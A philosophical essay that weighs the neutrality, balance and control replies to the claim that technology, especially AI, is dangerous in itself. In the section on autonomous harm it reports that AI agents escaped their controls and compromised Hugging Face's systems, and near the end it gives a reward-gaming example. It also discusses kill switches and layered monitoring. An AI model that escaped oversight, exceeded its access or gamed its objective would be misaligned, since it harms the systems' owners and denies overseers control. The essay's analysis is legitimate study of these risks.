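# "Tools are neutral" and "we can always pull the plug": how to judge the standard replies to the claim that technology is dangerous in itself

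## The charge that technology is dangerous in itself, and the three replies

A technology is dangerous in itself if its harms do not depend on someone choosing to misuse it. Critics have made this charge against textile machinery, nuclear reactors and, especially in 2026, artificial intelligence. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, several researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, warned within one week that AI systems acting outside human control could destroy humanity. People who want to reject or soften the charge usually give one of three replies. The neutrality reply is that a tool is neither good nor bad and that fault lies with whoever uses it. The balance reply is that a technology's benefits equal or exceed its harms. The control reply is that humans stay in control and can stop the technology if it goes wrong.

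The political scientist H. L. Nieburg gave the neutrality reply when he wrote that science and technology are "essentially amoral and their uses ambivalent". The American political theorist Langdon Winner quotes this line in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) as an instance of the conventional view. He complained that studies of technology kept stalling at this point. The researcher would show that some technology had brought about some social change, remark that it could do astounding good or evil, and leave mankind to decide which.

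President Trump gave the balance reply on the tarmac at Joint Base Andrews, when a reporter asked what he would tell families who feared that AI would leave their children without jobs. He answered that AI had been amazing because "we have more jobs, more people working right now" than ever before. The New Republic's *Try to Make Any Sense of This Trump Answer on the Future* called this untrue because unemployment was 4.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent in 2023 and 2.5 percent in 1953. That doesn't quite answer his claim, which was about the number of people working. In a growing population, that number can reach a record even as the unemployment rate rises. A bigger problem with his answer is that he described the present when the families were worried about the future. Neither figure shows how many jobs exist because of AI, either, and the balance reply depends on that.

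The control reply also comes from Trump, in an interview with Bev Turner of the British channel GB News that Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026) dates to 2 September. Asked whether machines might one day turn on people, he said, according to Axios, that we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." The interview also contained traces of the other replies. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект*, he predicted that AI would be positive and that someone would fix its negatives, and said that computers come from us and that it will always start with us.

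### Earlier versions of the dispute

Early philosophical writing on technology was optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* begins with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), a literary fantasy in which technology leads to human flourishing. It finds similar confidence in Karl Marx, who blamed the evils of industrial capitalism on the bourgeois economy rather than on its machines. This is roughly the neutrality reply, with an economic system in place of the user. Attitudes changed with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that bans machines for fear that they will replace humankind, and for most of the following century the philosophers who wrote on technology were critics of it. But a critic of technology need not think it dangerous in itself. Martin Heidegger saw technology's grip on modern society as a symptom of a mistaken attitude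 towards Being that had been growing for almost 25 centuries.

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing in a series by British computer pioneers. Turing reasoned that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. The remark looks like the control reply only out of context, because Turing granted the off switch for the sake of argument and gave no reason to think it would work.

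It is open to dispute how seriously Turing meant this. He went on to say that a similar danger and humiliation threatens us from the pig or the rat, a comparison that favours reading the passage as a joke. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reads it that way, as a joke with some common sense in it at the expense of people who feared out-of-control machines. Hearing his tone of voice might have helped settle the question, but *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes that no recording exists and that only the script survives, in the Turing Archive.

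In 1977 Winner listed three beliefs about technology that had once seemed entirely reliable but that many writers had come to doubt: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is neutral, a means whose benefit or harm depends on how people use it. He explained why people would believe this. Makers know how their products are put together and taken apart. Aristotle ranked craft above mere experience because the craftsman knows why a thing works, and not only that it works. Control is also part of the idea of design, since people devise tools for purposes they have already chosen.

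Belief in firm control is a more general form of the control reply, and belief in neutrality is the neutrality reply. Belief in the maker's knowledge supports both, because nobody can be confident of stopping a process they do not understand, and it seems harsh to blame users for an effect that even the maker failed to foresee. The balance reply has no counterpart on the list, but it also depends on knowledge, because a tally of benefits and harms is only as good as the forecasts that go into it. Winner called the three beliefs conspicuously reasonable. His list records that many authors came to doubt them, which does not show that they are false.

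### What "dangerous in itself" can mean

The charge is hard to judge partly because the word "technology" has become so broad. Winner compared its definitions in two editions of Webster's dictionary. In the one he dates to 1909, "technology" meant industrial science, the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961 it meant the totality of means that a people employs to provide itself with the objects of material culture, and he thought even that was too narrow for how people used the word. It is nearly impossible to assess a charge against all of those means at once, but possible to assess one against a specific technology such as leaded petrol.

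The phrase "dangerous in itself" also causes trouble, because it covers at least four complaints. The plainest is that a technology exists to do harm. When soldiers release nerve gas and people die, the gas has worked as its designers intended. To answer this complaint, a defender of the neutrality reply must say that the blame falls wholly on those who order and carry out the attack, and that the canister in the bunker is as neutral as a bucket. That is awkward to say of a substance with hardly any other use, although the defender can point out that a state may hold a weapon only to deter others.

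Other technologies do harm in ordinary use. Motorists who bought leaded petrol in the 1960s used it as its makers intended, and the lead in their exhaust poisoned children. A defender of leaded petrol couldn't blame misuse, and would have to turn to the balance reply and argue that cheap fuel for smooth-running engines was worth the damage.

Harm can also come from accident or competition, without ill will. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* retells a story by the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager in a household that struggles to make rent. She has an old hand-me-down laptop, no money for antivirus software and no time to learn about the free kind. After a run of small misfortunes, the laptop's camera, microphone and keyboard are recording her without her knowledge. The essay traces her exposure to the history of computer security, which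 developed to protect armies and large organisations from well-financed enemies and still produces tools too complicated for her. The neutrality reply accounts for the person who broke into the laptop, but it doesn't explain why Jessica was such an easy victim, since nobody had decided that she should be.

Competition is a clearer case. Nair (2026) reports in *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'* that Trump warned in a live call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that slowing AI development could benefit China. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way about the United States. Both governments may then skip safety checks they would have liked to keep, though neither wishes anyone harm. This is a problem for the control reply, because each side expects to lose if it is the first to switch its systems off.

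Finally, a machine may do harm because it acts on its own. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. In July 2026 agents from the AI company OpenAI escaped their controls and, as Axios describes it, worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Someone who gives the neutrality reply will look for the user at fault and may find a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. A defender of technology therefore has to rely mostly on the control reply here, and the incident is evidence about how well the controls held.

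Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics and who had warned in a 1960 article about machines too fast for people to interrupt, used a game to explain how a machine could escape its maker's control. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* sets out the conditions he had in mind: all the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion scores them as better or worse, and the player can adjust its moves to score higher. Under those conditions, a program can learn to beat the person who wrote it, even though everything it can do derives from that person's work. It needs neither malice nor consciousness to do this. The argument's reach is limited because much of life has no agreed scoring rule, but an AI agent that works towards a measurable goal comes fairly close to the case Wiener described.

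The same essay warns that many of Wiener's successors assume what defenders of the control reply deny. These critics imagine an adversary that sees through every trap and escapes every restraint, so it follows immediately that nobody can stop it.

Some versions of the charge assume even more. Seng (2016), in *David Skrbina. The Metaphysics of Technology*, reviews a book in which Skrbina treats technology as a law of the universe, comparable to gravity, that drives evolution towards order and intelligence whatever people do. On Skrbina's account, tools served human purposes until around 1200. In a later phase, not yet complete, intelligent computers, nanomachines and products of biotechnology will serve purposes of their own, with humans as their raw material. If that were right, all three replies would fail, because nobody would be choosing, bargaining or stopping anything. Seng objects that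 people shape technology as well as being shaped by it, and that it has also cured diseases and connected families across continents. He adds, fairly it seems, that Skrbina accuses Heidegger and others of mysticism while himself believing in a universal ordering principle that guides all things. The charge hardly needs such a large claim, since the lead harmed the children who breathed it in whether or not technology is a law of the universe.

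### The replies as arguments

Set out in steps, the neutrality reply runs as follows.

1. A technology is dangerous in itself only if it does harm without anyone misusing it.
2. Artefacts carry no values of their own, only those of their users.
3. If artefacts carry no values of their own, every harm they do comes from someone's misuse. *(This premise carries the weight.)*
4. So no technology is dangerous in itself, and the fault for its harms lies with users.

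Premise 2 is the value-neutrality thesis, which has a large philosophical literature, but a reader can accept it and still reject the conclusion. An avalanche has no values either, yet it kills people whom nobody has wronged. The defender needs premise 3, a claim about where harms come from, and leaded petrol appears to be a counterexample. The defender could broaden "misuse" to include carelessness and ignorance, so that the maker who ran no tests and the official who asked for none both count as misusers. This helps to some extent, but if "misuse" is defined broadly enough, the premise becomes true by definition, since some human being could always have acted differently. It then no longer rules out anything the critic feared.

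The balance reply needs a common scale.

1. The benefits and harms of a technology fit on one scale, on which enough benefit makes up for any harm. *(This premise carries the weight.)*
2. On that scale, the benefits of this technology equal or exceed its harms.
3. People may go ahead with a technology whose benefits equal or exceed its harms.
4. So people may go ahead with this one.

When outcomes are uncertain, the usual way to fill in premise 2 is to compute expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, $EV = \sum_i p_i v_i$. If a technology has a 99 percent chance of bringing a benefit worth 10 and a 1 percent chance of a loss of 500, its expected value is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, and the balance reply succeeds. If the loss is 5,000 instead, the expected value is 9.9 − 50 = −40.1, and the reply fails. The verdict can therefore depend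 on the size of one unlikely loss, and people who disagree about that size can reach opposite verdicts. Premise 1 matters even more, because the calculation requires that the loss can be given a number at all. Extinction is an irreversible loss that no later benefit can make up for, and it is far from obvious what number to give it. A person might also reject premise 1 if the benefits go to one group and the harms to another.

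The control reply has more moving parts than its one-line versions suggest.

1. People will notice when the technology starts to go wrong.
2. They will then be able to stop it. *(This premise carries the weight.)*
3. They will decide to stop it.
4. The harm it does before it stops will be small enough to bear.
5. So people can live with the danger.

Trump's critics attacked premise 2. In TheWrap's *Jen Psaki Argues Trump Doesn't Even Know What AI Is*, the television host Jen Psaki mocks the idea that people could turn off a runaway AI like a toaster. Axios makes the technical case that although a company can switch off individual servers, strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Both objections are sound against a single switch, but they are weaker against a better form of the reply, which Axios also describes, in which companies build layers of defence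 that detect suspicious behaviour, halt the agent and cut off its computing resources. Researchers do not yet know whether such layers would hold against a system that tries to evade them, so premise 2 is unproven but has not been shown to be false.

The word "people" in these premises also obscures which people have control. Somebody does control Jessica's laptop. For Wiener, loss of control meant that a machine escaped its designer, whereas the later critics in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* worried about machines that do what their designers want but fail everyone else. Showing that a company can stop its own product answers the first worry but not the second.

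### Denying a charge and living with it

Suppose a doctor prescribes a cancer drug and the patient has read that it damages the heart. The doctor might say that it doesn't, and that the patients whose hearts were damaged had taken ten times the dose. She might instead agree that it damages the heart but say that the tumour is worse. Or she might agree and promise to do monthly scans and stop the treatment at the first bad one. She denies the charge only in the first reply. In the other two, she accepts it and argues that the patient can still take the drug.

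The three replies divide in the same way. The neutrality reply is that the technology was never dangerous in itself. The balance reply is that its benefits outweigh the danger, and the control reply is that people can keep the danger in check. A zoo that keeps a tiger behind good bars protects its visitors, but the tiger is still dangerous and the zoo has to maintain the bars.

People often switch between denial and management without saying so, and Trump did this within a single month. In the GB News interview, he offered a device for stopping dangerous machines. In the call to Huang, Nair reports, he dismissed the fear that AI could take over the world as a hoax. A person can consistently hold both views, with the device as a fallback in case the fear is justified, but the two need different evidence. The device needs no testing if the fear is a hoax, but if people's safety depends on it,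 the main question is whether it is reliable, and calling the fear a hoax removes the reason to check.

The neutrality reply is the most ambitious of the three, because if it succeeds, nobody needs to weigh technology's benefits against its harms or show that we can switch it off. In its general form, it is also the easiest to refute, because one clear case of a technology causing harm without being misused is enough. Its defender can always fall back on the narrower claim that a particular tool is neutral, which may well be true of hammers.

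## Whether tools are neutral

The neutrality reply depends on the value-neutrality thesis, that artefacts have no values of their own. Most philosophers of technology reject it, while many engineers find it too obvious to need an argument. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) quotes Noam Chomsky as reportedly saying that technology is like a hammer, which doesn't care whether its owner builds a house with it or crushes somebody's skull. Hardly anyone has defended the thesis at length. The main exception is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, whose chapter *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) takes its title from a slogan of the American gun lobby.

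### The case for neutrality

Pitt's thesis is that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". Heyndels points out that Pitt is making a claim about what artefacts can be, not only about what most of them are like. One artefact that embodies a value would therefore refute the thesis, even if nobody had ever built it, so a critic can agree that hammers are neutral. On a weaker version of the thesis, artefacts do embody values, but the good and bad values always cancel out. Heyndels doubts that adding up values this way makes sense, and it is hard to see why the total would always be zero.

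By a value, Pitt means someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement moves that person to act. People endorse things and bridges don't. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. If artefacts held values in more than a trivial sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts.
2. People cannot do this.
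3. So artefacts hold no values, or hold them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second step with the plans of a road overpass, which show a height next to a double-headed arrow. If that number is the designer's value, he asks, why isn't the depth of the roadbed a value too? In the finished overpass he can see only bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He also notes that one object can mean different things to different people. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as the first step of a professional career, so if the stadium contains values, it is unclear whose they are.

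The word "trivial" in the conclusion covers cases like an engineer's choice between a proven method of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper one. She has to decide how sure she must be that the cheaper method is safe, and her answer depends on how she weighs money against lives. Pitt grants that the ceiling reflects her values, but he sees nothing special about technology in that, because everything else people decide reflects their values too. He also has a moral motive, since he thinks people who blame the machine are excusing themselves when machines don't make anybody do anything.

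The philosopher Thomas Ferretti describes another route to the same conclusion, which starts from the idea that technology is knowledge. Calculus helps engineers launch a satellite that monitors the climate, and it also helps them aim a missile in an unjust war, so it seems silly to call calculus good or bad. Ferretti adds that knowledge is also power, so a neutral body of knowledge can still make a society more unequal if only people who were already powerful have it.

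The weak point in Pitt's case is his definition of a value as an act of endorsement. Under that definition no object could have a value, so there was no need to examine the overpass for one. Miller complains that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Heyndels objects that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, rather than the act of endorsing it. On Heyndels's definition, it is at least an open question whether an object can be fair or unfair.

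### Values in the design

Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) gave the critics their favourite example. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built some two hundred low overpasses over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, he chose the height to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beaches. The argument is that the bridges themselves were political, because Moses chose their shape to produce a social result and it kept producing that result whatever later drivers and officials intended. Winner also thought that some technologies need a particular social order to run at all. His main example was nuclear power, which he thought a society could not have while keeping democratic social forms.

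A defender of neutrality will answer that the prejudice was Moses's and not a property of the bridges. Pitt imagines a bus maker who sees an opportunity to sell lower buses, which could carry the very people Moses wanted to exclude under the same bridges.

The story itself is also doubtful. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it counterfactual and compares its spread to a game of Chinese whispers. In one retelling, Moses is an architect, the parkways are the only roads to the beaches, and Winner discovered the low bridges himself. Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro took it from two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Koppelman recalled noticing a low bridge, pulling over and measuring it with his arm, but Joerges notes that he was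 speaking almost half a century after the event. Winner still told the story on Koppelman's authority in the preface to a second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, the book that reprinted his essay.

Another difficulty is that New York bars buses and other commercial vehicles from most of its parkways. If this ban was already in place when Moses was building, the low bridges kept out only vehicles that were prohibited anyway.

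Heyndels thinks the history hardly matters, since the thesis is about what artefacts can be and an invented bridge would refute it as well as a real one. That's right as an answer to Pitt, but someone who wants to know whether real tools often carry values needs cases with better evidence.

Miller gives the example of benches that cities install with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. He proposes that an object embodies a value if it meets three conditions: its function is itself good or bad, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features.

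His grimmest example comes from the philosopher Eric Katz, who studied the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, to burn bodies faster. They had no ornament, and they did not keep each person's ashes separate, because no family would come to collect them. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for combining these features.

The bench is a less certain case because of the third condition. Bars between seats also help old people stand up, and a city council could say it bought them for that reason. To check this, one would have to look at the council's records or see whether it fitted the bars only where homeless people slept.

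Miller also answers Pitt's charge of triviality by pointing out that objects last, whereas a council can repeal a rule in an afternoon. The builders of the New York subway gave little thought to people in wheelchairs and filled it with staircases and narrow platforms. New Yorkers may now care about access much more than their great-grandparents did, but to provide it everywhere they would have to dig up much of the system and move the water mains and power cables around it. Pitt's argument doesn't account for the difference between an ordinary decision and one that is so expensive to undo.

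Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but gives some of the best answers to his arguments. Miller objects to Pitt's first premise on the grounds that embedded values, like the purpose of the bars, often escape notice. Heyndels replies that the premise only requires that someone could find the value, even if it is hard to find. Miller also argues that a reflective danger sign embodies the value of safety, since an unreadable one would protect nobody. A defender of neutrality can reply that the metal and paint are still neutral and that drivers supply the meaning.

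Heyndels's own objection seems to be the better one. Pitt searches the overpass for values as if a physicist could describe it completely. But physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape without revealing that a loose head makes it a bad hammer. That requires knowing what hammers are for, and researchers find out what things are for all the time. Biologists did it for the heart, and historians do it for buildings using letters, plans and budgets. If a city's files show that it ordered the bars to drive homeless people away, someone has identified the value using ordinary evidence. Joerges and Winner's dispute about Moses is also about what the evidence shows, and better evidence could settle it.

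The defender of neutrality can still say that the files only reveal the values of the people who ordered the bench. Heyndels nearly grants this. He writes that the values in artefacts derive from what people intend or culpably fail to notice, and that responsibility still lies with people. The two sides then differ mostly over whether to say that an artefact "has" those values. A will has a dead woman's wishes in it, although paper can't wish, and it is natural to say in the same way that a bench has values in it.

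Even if Miller is right, embodying a bad value is different from being dangerous in itself. Leaded petrol passes his test, because making engines run smoothly was a reasonable justification for adding lead, but it was still harmful. Conversely, a bench with bars added out of spite does no harm in a park that nobody visits. Showing that a technology is dangerous in itself therefore requires looking at what it does as well as what its makers intended.

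### The person with the gun

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that the source of an action lies in the person and the object together, not in either alone. An angry man without a gun can shout or throw a punch, and a gun in a drawer does nothing. Together they can kill someone across a street in a second, and the man may now form a purpose that he didn't have when unarmed. Latour concluded that the man with the gun is a new agent, distinct from both the man and the gun, and that this agent does the shooting. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek takes a similar view. In a passage that Miller quotes, he locates agency in "the assembly of both", though he adds that he does not mean to deny human responsibility.

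Latour thinks the power of things always depends on what they are combined with. Joerges describes Latour teasing Winner on this point. Latour had written about automatic doors that discriminate against people with their arms full, who are mostly employees on modest pay, and he readily added that the doors also discriminate against millionaires who are carrying boxes.

A defender of neutrality can reply that people respond differently to carrying guns. Miller, who isn't a defender, provides good examples. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of compulsory military service in a non-combat job, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada wrote that it was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. If carrying similar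 objects bores one man and thrills another, the difference would seem to lie in the men and their surroundings.

That is a fair objection to the idea that a gun does the same thing to everyone. But comparing Miller with Canada changes the person as well as the situation. It is more useful to compare Canada with the gun and Canada without it, and by his own account he was more likely to shoot somebody when he had it. An essay from Santa Clara University argues, more modestly than Latour, that a gun does not compel its owner to kill, but that owning it can affect his habits and emotions and incline him to act in certain ways.

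Someone who defends the neutrality of tools can accept that guns incline people to shoot and still insist that a jury should convict the man. Neither claim requires treating the man and his gun as a new, combined agent. Doing so may even make it harder to assign responsibility, because it is unclear how anyone would punish such an agent, or what would become of it when the man put the gun down.

### Designs that lean

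In OEB's *On Good and Evil* (2023), a conference essay, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes an expert who told him that AI was a neutral technology, equally suited to good and evil. Floridi replies that the expert had confused two reasons why a ball might be at rest: either nothing is pushing it, or two equal forces are pushing it in opposite directions. The physics is loose, since gravity and the floor both act on a ball at rest on the floor, but the distinction is useful. On his account, a technology is never free of moral forces, because designers always build with some people and some uses in mind. When a technology looks neutral, the good and bad forces happen to balance, and a designer can change that balance. Floridi calls such technologies double-charged. His position resembles the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law, that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral.

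Floridi's examples are mostly blades. It would be difficult to kill anyone with the small, blunt knife a parent gives a child for spreading butter. A bayonet is long and sharp enough to reach a human heart, but it spreads Nutella badly. A kitchen knife is somewhere in between. He applies the same thinking to nuclear power. We can't judge how good or bad its civilian and military uses are just from the fact that it has both, though people often call it neutral for that reason.

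A defender of neutrality can answer that these forces are a figure of speech for what people will probably do. A shipwrecked soldier might use his bayonet only to open coconuts. That is true, but if the same people would probably do more harm with bayonets than with butter knives, that difference is enough for Floridi's argument, whether or not we call it a force.

A more serious problem is that Floridi gives no way to measure which way a design leans. He says that digital technologies, including AI, lean strongly towards good "when properly designed", and he treats the harmful ones as exceptions to put right. This lets him dismiss almost any evidence against his claim, because any harmful technology can be called improperly designed. A broad enough definition of "misuse" protects the neutrality reply in much the same way. Floridi does allow that reasonable people can weigh a case differently.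 He says that the European Union's AI Act treats facial recognition as likely to bring more risks than advantages, and that other countries may judge it otherwise.

### How a tool changes what people do

The philosopher David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, explains how a design can favour some choices over others without any mysterious forces. An invention reduces the time, money, effort, discomfort or embarrassment involved in reaching some goal, and people then do more of what has become easier. Morrow imagines a theatre lover called Iris who lives three hours from New York and goes to amateur productions in her own town. When a fast train cuts the journey to one hour, she starts going to Broadway, although her tastes haven't changed and nobody has forced her.

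The same reasoning applies to harmful acts. Suppose that 1,000 people could each save something by dumping their rubbish in a wood. Their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20 units, and each of them dumps if the gain is greater than the cost. At a cost of $c$, the number who dump is

$$N(c) = 1000 \times \frac{20 - c}{20}.$$

If dumping waste costs 12 units, 400 people do it. Then a firm starts to hire out a cheap tipping truck, which cuts the cost to 8 units, and 600 people dump. The 200 newcomers gain between 8 and 12 units from dumping. Their character hasn't changed, and they wanted to avoid the disposal fee just as much before the truck arrived.

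They may also have consciences. Morrow suggests that one could represent a conscience as a penalty for acting unethically. Let the penalty be 5 for everyone, so that the original 12 units consist of 5 of guilt and 7 of effort. The truck reduces the effort to 3 and leaves the guilt unchanged, so the total falls to 8. The 200 newcomers feel as guilty about dumping as before, but the guilt is no longer enough to stop them.

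The result depends on how the gains are spread. If 500 people stood to gain 2 units and the other 500 stood to gain 18, only the second group would dump, whether dumping cost 12 units or 8. The truck would not change how many people dumped, so it would be neutral in that respect. It therefore takes evidence to show that a tool changes conduct, and a philosopher can't show this for every tool at once.

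The obvious defence of neutrality is that all 600 people who dumped rubbish in a wood are at fault. The example shows only that there would have been less wrongdoing without the truck, which is consistent with all of them being at fault. To refute the neutrality reply, a critic needs a case in which the tool does harm even though its users are decent and know what they are doing.

Morrow's version of the value-neutrality thesis is that an invention can do more harm than good only if people have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if it is right to condemn someone merely for having it, so wanting to hurt strangers counts but failing to stick to a diet doesn't. The clause about ignorance covers cases such as thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug whose side effects far outweighed its benefits, although its makers and users may have meant well.

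His best example is fishing. Suppose ten boats share a fishery, and with simple nets an extra week at sea would not pay for the fuel. With industrial gear, each extra week earns the boat 10 units, but it uses up breeding stock and later costs every boat 2. A captain who goes alone is 8 units better off. If all ten go, each gains 10 and loses 20, a net loss of 10. A captain who stayed in port while the other nine went would lose 18. Each captain therefore has a reason to go whatever the others do, and together they ruin the fishery, though they all understand what is happening and none of them wants it.

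Morrow argues that impatience can have a similar effect. Many people would get more out of ten years of piano practice than ten years of television, but television is more fun on any given evening. Once they have a television they stop practising, and as more families stay at home, everyone has less reason to go to community meetings.

The philosopher John Danaher discusses Morrow's argument in an essay for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. He is not sure that the captains are blameless, and thinks a captain who understands overfishing and does it anyway deserves some censure. There is some support for this view. A captain who stayed in port would give up 8 units but save his nine rivals a total of 18, so perhaps he ought to stay there. Danaher also thinks that the clause about ignorance makes the thesis too easy to defend, and that only blameworthy ignorance should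 count.

Morrow has two answers to the charge that the users are vicious. First, morality can demand only so much, and most people would not condemn a captain for wanting to keep up with the other boats. Second, even if that preference is a fault, nearly everyone has it. He compares blaming the fault and excusing the gear to insisting that the problem with a toxic insecticide is human susceptibility to poison.

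The second answer is stronger because it does not depend on where we draw the line between a weakness and a vice. Designers make tools for real people. If a tool would be harmless only among morally perfect people, that is a fact about the tool, and its makers and regulators need to know it, whatever we think of the captains.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who say "guns don't kill, people kill" usually mean at least three things: that the gun has no values, that it has no effect on how people act, and that its designers bear no blame.

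The claim that objects have no values holds in Pitt's sense, since a gun does not endorse anything. In the looser sense in which a legal will contains a person's wishes, the death-camp furnaces are a convincing counterexample. But the choice of sense matters little, because neither of the other two claims follows from the first. A poisoned cake, for example, has no values, but it still kills the guests, and the baker is still a murderer.

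The claim that tools have no effect on conduct is false in general, though it may be true of particular tools in particular places. Careful defenders of neutrality don't make it. *All Technology is Value-neutral* describes technology as adding or removing ways for people to get from one state of the world to another, and denies only that these ways have any value before somebody takes them. Someone who accepts that description accepts everything the truck example requires. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* describes the opposing view as the claim that a society in which guns circulate freely is a different place from one that strictly controls them, which is compatible with the neutrality claim.

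The claim that designers bear no blame is also false as a general rule, though it may excuse some designers. How much blame a designer bears seems to depend on what she could foresee and what she could have built instead. Few people hold the pioneers of aviation responsible for bombing, although, as Morrow points out, the Italians were killing people from aeroplanes within a decade of the Wright brothers' first flight. The pioneers could hardly have prevented this by building a different aeroplane. The designers of an HP camera that in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's may have had no bad intentions either, but they could have tried it on more people before they sold it. Heyndels says of such cases that ignorance is sometimes culpable. The engineers who designed the death-camp furnaces must have foreseen how they would be used.

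Miller describes what can happen when engineers treat the neutrality of tools as a blanket excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that he had exploited the technician's "often blind devotion to his task", and that technicians worked without scruples because technology seemed morally neutral. His confession alone doesn't show that engineers in general reason this way, but it does show that the belief was useful to him.

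Morrow is right that people who reject the value-neutrality thesis still have to argue separately for any particular rule, such as a law that punishes inventors for whatever their inventions do. He himself argues against such a law. Nobody can foresee how an invention will combine with others that don't yet exist, and engineers who feared punishment for a stranger's abuse of their work would build very little. He doesn't regard these reasons as decisive.

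In *Technology: Autonomous or Neutral* (1990), Hans Oberdiek observes that two conflicting views of technology both imply that scientists and engineers bear little moral responsibility for their inventions. The first is that technology is neutral and controlled entirely by the people who use it. The second, argued by the French thinker Jacques Ellul, is that technology is autonomous, so it develops by its own blind laws and nobody controls it. Oberdiek rejects both. He thinks that Ellul's theory seems to explain so much that it explains nothing, and that defenders of neutrality overlook how technologies embody the values of particular people, institutions and classes.

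People often hold both views, even though a tool that is wholly under its users' control cannot also be developing by laws of its own. A guide from Aberystwyth University cites the writer Michael Shallis as observing that belief in neutrality commonly goes with technological determinism. Floridi's expert, for example, said that technology will be developed anyway and that it is up to people to use it rightly. This excuses the engineer both because he couldn't have stopped the technology and because somebody else misused it.

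### Comparing the same people with and without the tool

One way to test the claim that a tool is neutral is to compare how much harm the same people would do with it and without it. If they would do equal harm either way, the tool is neutral in the sense that matters for danger, whatever its makers wanted. If they would do more harm with it, the tool contributes to the harm, and a critic can say so without claiming that the tool has values or that its users are innocent.

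In this comparison, "without the tool" has to mean with whatever people would have used instead. If the town's residents would have borrowed a neighbour's van when they couldn't hire a truck, the truck may account for far fewer than 200 extra dumpers. The comparison also has to include people who don't use the tool, because the harm may fall on them. In an example Morrow takes from Winner, the mechanical tomato harvester saved large farms money and time. They sold their tomatoes for less, the price fell, and small farmers had to pick more by hand to earn the same income.

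The test can also show that a tool has a good influence. Danaher notes that if technology can incline people towards harm, it can also incline them towards good. For example, it can make a fishing quota cheaper to monitor, so that captains can trust one another to stay in port. The test works less well for an AI agent, because there may be no act by a person to compare.

But it does work for comparing two designs, which is often the more practical question. Floridi mentions the long American debate about smart guns, which fire only for a verified user. A child who finds a loaded gun in a drawer can shoot his sister with it if it is an ordinary gun, but not if it is a smart gun with a working lock.

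## Whether the user is at fault when the tool is an AI agent

The claim that tools are neutral is easiest to believe about a tool like a hammer, which a person has to swing. For machines that choose their own next step, its defenders still depend on an answer that Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, gave in *Science* in September 1960. Wiener (1960) had warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers did not foresee. Samuel replied that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or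 deny that people have a will.

Samuel kept defending his view against Wiener for two decades. Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the subject was neither a myth nor a threat to man. In comments on an early paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's 1952 opinion, which matched his own, that the dangers of machines were only those of human stupidity in material form. He wrote that this conclusion was still valid even though computers had become far more complex, and that people who followed the later Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

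### What the programmer puts in

Samuel had built a learning machine himself, a checkers program that rated each position with a weighted sum, $V = \sum_i w_i f_i$. Each $f_i$ measured some feature of the board, such as which side had more pieces, and each $w_i$ set how much that feature counted. Samuel supplied the features, and the program adjusted the weights as it played. In time it played better than he did, but he could still look through the features and weights to see why it preferred one move to another.

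Everything such a program does comes from what people gave it, but it doesn't follow that they intended everything it does. Samuel needs that second claim to treat a machine's apparent intentions as the programmer's. A parliament writes every word of a tax code, and accountants still find loopholes that no member had in mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an old example from a boat-racing game, in which a program learned to collect the same few targets over and over instead of finishing the course. The scoring rule produced this behaviour, although the people who wrote it presumably wanted a race. Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will leaves out unintended behaviour that has an ordinary explanation.

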